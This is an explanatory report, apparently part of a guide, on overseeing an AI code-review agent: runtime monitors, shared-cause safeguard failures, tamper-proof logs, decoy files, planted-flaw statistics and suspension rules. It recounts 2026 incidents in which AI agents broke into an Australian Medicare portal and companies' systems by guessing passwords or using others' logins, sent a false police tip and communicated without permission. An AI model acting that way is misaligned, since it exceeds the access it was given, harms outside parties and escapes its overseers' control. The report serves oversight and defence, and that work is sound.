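In runtime assurance, a simple program monitors the complex controller that normally runs a system. If the controller is about to leave the conditions that engineers have shown to be safe, the program hands control to a simple, thoroughly verified backup. Lui Sha described the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller had a backup based on the older 747's. F-16 fighters carry a similar system. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over from the pilot, pulls up and then returns control.

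The program has to switch while the backup can still recover. Suppose a learned system drives a vehicle at 20 metres per second, the backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and switching takes half a second:

distance needed = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 50 metres

The backup must therefore take over at least 50 metres before an obstacle. Engineers have to verify the monitoring program, the backup and the distance sensor, but they can treat the learned system as untrusted.

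This would suit the review agent if the official later let it isolate components. A simple program could block the agent from isolating more than five components a day, or any component that supports an essential service, and call an analyst instead. The agent raises 488 alarms a year, or about 1.3 a day, so if alarms arrived at random, the limit would interrupt normal work about once a year. A fault that made the agent flag everything could disconnect only five components before an analyst had to step in.

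No simple program can do the same for clean reports, because nothing measures how close the agent is to missing a flaw. The owner can still have a program change the result to "not reviewed" whenever the records show that the agent skipped a file or ran out of time.

### Safeguards that fail together

Adding layers of protection is usually less effective than it looks, because one cause can defeat several layers at once. Engineers call this common-mode failure. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, for example, one tsunami disabled almost all the emergency generators.

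Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with a beta factor, the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others. Suppose each safeguard fails once in 100 demands and the beta factor is 10%:

chance that both of two fail ≈ 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00108

| Safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a beta factor of 10% |
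|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The third safeguard adds almost nothing, so the owner would do better to remove the common cause. Nobody knows the beta factor for safeguards around AI agents, and 10% may be too low when the safeguards include similar models.

In 2026, several AI developers discovered by accident that their models' security breaches had a common cause. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a series of tests run by Irregular, and that the same series had led to breaches by the other three developers' models. The four developers had separate staff and rules, but all relied on one tester's set-up.

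Anthropic's own safeguards had a similar weakness. The company admits that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. The prompt also told the model that it had no internet access, but that statement depended on the configuration, so both failed together.

The review agent's owner can look for causes that would defeat several safeguards at once by listing any administrator, supplier, power supply, model or assumption that each pair of safeguards shares. If one administrator's account controls the network switch, the log server and the command that stops the agent, anyone who steals that account's password can defeat all three. Staff should then test the list by disabling each shared element and checking which safeguards still work.

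### Watching the agent in service

Monitoring begins with records that the review agent can't alter. The agent could send its records to a separate machine over a one-way link, so that it can add entries but never edit them. Each entry should include the time and a cryptographic hash of the previous entry, which makes a deleted entry easy to detect. The owner should log the model version, the files the agent read, the tests it ran and every verdict, including those that found no problems.

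On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published a list of incident practices for AI agents that recommends keeping records of rejected actions, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). These records are valuable because an agent's repeated requests for things it is not allowed to have show what it would try to obtain if a control failed. They are also dangerous because they contain code and details of unrepaired flaws. Participants in a NIST workshop recognized this tension between preserving evidence and protecting what it contains, MeriTalk reports. The owner should encrypt the log and give very few people the key.

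Next, the separate testing team plants flaws in the ordinary queue every month and compares the agent's results with the team's list of those flaws. This is the only step that measures what the agent misses while it is working.

The owner also sets alarms for unusual actions. Some use canaries, which are decoy files or accounts that no legitimate task would touch. If the review agent opens a decoy outside its test area, it has crossed its boundary, whatever the reason. Anthropic has built a program that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the program finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before that, Anthropic monitored some risky tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. A reviewer who reads one run in ten has a 90% chance of missing an incident that occurs in only one run.

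Alarms need testing too, because a quiet alarm could mean either that nothing has happened or that the alarm doesn't work. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes mock attacks that CISA ran against two critical infrastructure organizations at their request. Security staff at one never noticed the attackers, who took over several workstations and moved on to other systems, while staff at the other caught and isolated the first intrusion. People can also overrule a working alarm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which left the tasks in use.

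Finally, the authorization should name a person who can stop the agent, and a deputy to cover absences. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar notes that, by OpenAI's own account, one of its teams had seen agents communicating without permission in late May but had not escalated the matter (Casar, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. The FedScoop opinion article *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* describes the same weakness in an imagined exercise, in which an analyst detects an intruder using a stolen login but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account.

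The person in charge needs a stop command that cancels the agent's logins as well as switching off its machine. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that isolating a single computer may not contain an agent that can reach other tools and services. The October practices also call for a policy on shutting down when a monitor fails, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. For the review agent, an automatic stop would be sensible, since an hour's pause would do almost no harm.

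### How soon planted flaws reveal a decline

A team that plants 25 flaws a month in the review agent's queue adds them to about 1,667 ordinary components, a rate of 1.5%. Suppose the agent's catch rate falls from 90% to 80%. The team wants an 80% chance of noticing, and no more than a 5% chance of a false warning if nothing has changed. The usual formula for the number of planted flaws is:

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

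Here p₀ is the old catch rate and p₁ the new one. The two constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For this fall, n = (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4)² ÷ 0.1², or about 69 flaws. Smaller declines take much longer to notice:

| Catch rate falls from 90% to | Planted flaws needed | Months at 25 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 253 | 10.1 |
| 80% | 69 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 20 | 0.8 |

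The team could issue a warning whenever the agent misses 12 or more of 69. An agent that still catches 90% would trigger the warning 4% of the time, and one that has fallen to 80% would trigger it 75% of the time. The 75% is slightly below the target because the formula is an approximation and the number of misses must be a whole number.

In the nearly three months before the warning, the weaker agent would miss about two more real flaws than its earlier version would have. The office can accept that, especially since it can have the earlier version recheck the roughly 4,600 components from that period. Without planted flaws, the office might not notice the decline during a three-year authorization, and the agent would miss about 30 more real flaws over that time.

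Over three years the team would complete 13 batches of 69, and an unchanged agent would have about a 41% chance of triggering at least one false warning. The team should therefore respond to a warning by immediately planting another batch, before anyone restricts the agent.

The overall detection rate can change little even when the agent gets much worse at catching one kind of flaw. In the earlier example, the agent caught 60% of unsafe settings, which made up a fifth of the network's flaws. If it caught only 30% of them, the overall rate would fall only to 84%, and the team would need about 179 planted flaws, or seven months, to notice. Five of the 25 flaws planted each month would be unsafe settings, and if the team tracked those separately, it would need only about 16 of them, or just over three months. The formula is only approximate for samples this small, and each extra category adds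 another chance of a false warning.

Planting flaws also takes up analysts' time. The agent would flag about 270 of the 300 planted flaws a year, and checking them at half a day each would add 135 days to the 244 that analysts already spend. To reduce this, the office could have the system mark most planted flaws as planted as soon as an analyst opens the alarm. It could leave a few unmarked for a full check, so that the exercise still tests the analysts.

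### How long real incidents went unnoticed in 2026

AI developers know their agents better than any customer does, and they keep detailed records. They still discovered many incidents late:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
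| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Late July at the latest | Google has given no date |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | Anthropic has given no date |

In the Medicare case, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute and turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

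OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, and emailed Services Australia 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. By Australian dates, OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach. The widely reported 84 days counts from 18 June, the date in the United States when the breach happened.

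Neither side's monitoring caught the agent at the time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the official investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's reporting rules may have contributed to the public silence. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI puts incidents affecting outsiders on what it calls its "Slow Track" for publication, for security reasons. An open flaw is a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the flaw's owner.

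The false police tip went undetected for 72 days. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, attributes that figure to Anthropic. The figure matches the dates in a statement by the police department, which said that Anthropic reported finding the tip on 28 September. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the White House also said that Anthropic discovered its latest set of incidents in late September.

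Irregular told Google about the Gemini breaches in late July, and Google confirmed them on 18 September after a newspaper report. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini did stop by itself in each case, but only after it had guessed a password or used someone else's login to get in, so the safety checks were not a good reason to keep the breaches quiet.

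Anthropic took longest to find the January incident, which its staff did not discover until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Casar makes a related complaint about the earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. It had gone undetected for about three months, and Anthropic did not start looking until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar doubts that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. He can't know this, but his doubt is reasonable because Anthropic admitted that it mostly reviewed samples.

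Prompt-reporting rules would shorten only part of these delays, because the deadline starts once the developer knows of the incident. A Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. If developers had to notify affected parties within the same limit, Services Australia would have heard after about 57 days instead of 83, and the police after 75 days instead of 81. Faster detection would have saved more time in both cases. On 9 October, US officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties.

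Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. TechRadar's contributor notes that organizations typically keep logs for 90 days. Services Australia's staff confirmed the flaw 88 days after the breach, so a 90-day log of the breach would have expired two days later. The review agent's misses may take years to surface, so its owner should keep the records of each review for as long as the component stays in service.

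### What the October practices cover

The NIST, NSA and CISA document lists ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but its advice may also apply to organizations that use them. The agencies expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the controls placed on them, so they recommend several kinds of monitoring and advise operators to test the monitors too.

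The practices deal with "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator has set. They also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agent is the source of these incidents, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the system is the target.

Actions that an attacker causes through hidden text or a planted trigger count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition. But an operator often can't tell at first whether an action was instructed. If the review agent began copying files, its owner would have to stop it before knowing whether a supplier had planted the behaviour. The office should therefore use the same emergency procedure in both cases.

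A report that wrongly comes back clean isn't a control incident either, because the agent stayed within its limits. An office could follow all ten practices and never learn about its ten misses. NIST is considering separate guidance for malfunctions and other unintended harm, according to MeriTalk, but it hasn't set a deadline.

TechRadar's contributor objects that the document neglects outside victims. By the article's count, developers disclosed roughly 30 reports of unauthorized agent behaviour between July and October, and about half involved an outside party. None of those outside parties was training or testing an agent, so the document wasn't written for them. It also tells developers to cancel only the logins they control, which leaves a victim to find and cancel the rest.

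The objection is partly unfair. The practices tell developers to notify organizations whose systems an agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target, and to give them timelines and transcripts. The author also works for a company that sells security services to possible victims. But the practices give those organizations little help in detecting an agent themselves, and Services Australia's experience suggests that they need it. An office can start by giving developers a contact address that somebody checks at all hours.

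### Which changes require new evidence

The official approved one frozen version of the agent with particular people and tools around it. A change to any of these leaves some of the evidence valid and makes some of it obsolete. The authorization should say in advance which is which:

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | What to do before use |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Catch and false-alarm rates; tests of its conduct; the supplier's records | Repeat all of these tests and get new records |
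| New instructions or settings | Catch and false-alarm rates; use of "not reviewed" | Run the planted flaws and some unreadable components |
| New tool or wider access | Tests that it stays within its limits | Repeat the escape tests and get the official's approval |
| New kind of software on the network | Rates for that kind of software | Plant new flaws in it |
| New analysts or procedure | How often supervisors correct the agent or overrule it wrongly | Test the people and the agent together |

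Small changes need the same treatment as large ones if they can affect the answers. One extra sentence in the instructions might make the agent stop reporting flaws it rates as minor. By contrast, replacing a broken disk in the log server affects the records but not the catch rate, so the owner only needs to check the logging.

Testers can compare two versions efficiently by giving both the same 200 planted flaws. Suppose the old version caught 180 (90%) and the new one caught 172 (86%). These rates look similar for samples of this size, but the new version might have missed 12 flaws that the old one caught and caught only four that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur only about 4% of the time. The testers should then check the 12 lost flaws for something in common.

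By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them, so in April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month. It flagged more than a tenth of the tasks for problems and required each repaired task to pass a new review before using it again. The review agent's owner should likewise accept new versions only as fast as the testers can test them, even if the supplier offers one every month.

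### When to suspend the agent

Suspending the agent has a downside, because it finds seven or eight flaws a month. Even if its catch rate fell to 80%, it would still find more than the 75 flaws a year that analysts would find by reviewing everything. Forbidden conduct is a reason to suspend the agent, but poor performance is therefore usually a reason only to restrict its work.

| Event | Immediate response | Condition for returning to normal |
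|---|---|---|
| The agent touches a decoy or tries to leave its test area | Stop it and cancel its logins automatically | The official approves a restart |
| Logging or monitoring fails | Stop it automatically | Staff show that both work again |
| The model's fingerprint doesn't match the approved version | Stop it and set aside its reports since the last match | The approved version reviews those components again |
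| The agent misses 12 of 69 planted flaws | Keep it running and plant another batch | The new batch shows no decline |
| A second batch confirms the decline | Give analysts the kind of flaw it now misses | A repaired version passes the full test |

Rules that distinguish these cases also help prevent overreaction. The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute warns that an organization that can't establish how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than it needs to. Good records let the owner stop one agent and keep the rest of the network running.

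Under the October practices, operators should rebuild from verified copies before a restart and check that the monitors, logs and stop commands work. They should also replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Anthropic did something similar in October after it extended its ban on live internet access to all internal evaluations. Its new measures blocked every reported case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This evidence is necessary but weak, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. Testers should also invent variations that the designers of the new controls haven't seen.

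### Fixed terms and continuous authorization

A fixed-term authorization ends on a set date unless the official renews it, while a continuous one stays valid as long as monitoring shows that the risk remains acceptable. The Defense Department's 2022 terms for continuous authorization require constant monitoring of security controls, active defence against attacks and a secure software supply chain.

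Continuous authorization lets staff review evidence every month instead of assembling a package every three years, and it lets the owner of an AI system install a tested update without restarting the whole process. Its weakness is that the monitors can show every security control working whether the review agent misses ten flaws a year or 50. Monitoring has to include monthly results on planted flaws, or the official will keep approving the system without knowing its error rate.

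Good monitoring can become outdated even if the agent does not change. The planted flaws may no longer resemble the ones attackers use, and no one could tell this from the monthly figures. Attackers' tools also keep improving.

The best arrangement for the review agent would therefore combine continuous monitoring with an approval that expires after a year. By then the team would have results on 300 planted flaws. If the agent caught 270, the 95% interval for its catch rate would run from about 86% to 93%, provided the planted flaws were realistic. The official should also ask how realistic they look in light of the flaws published over the past year, which earlier defeaters remain open and how long repairs now take. If the owner can't answer by the expiry date, the agent should stop running until the owner can.
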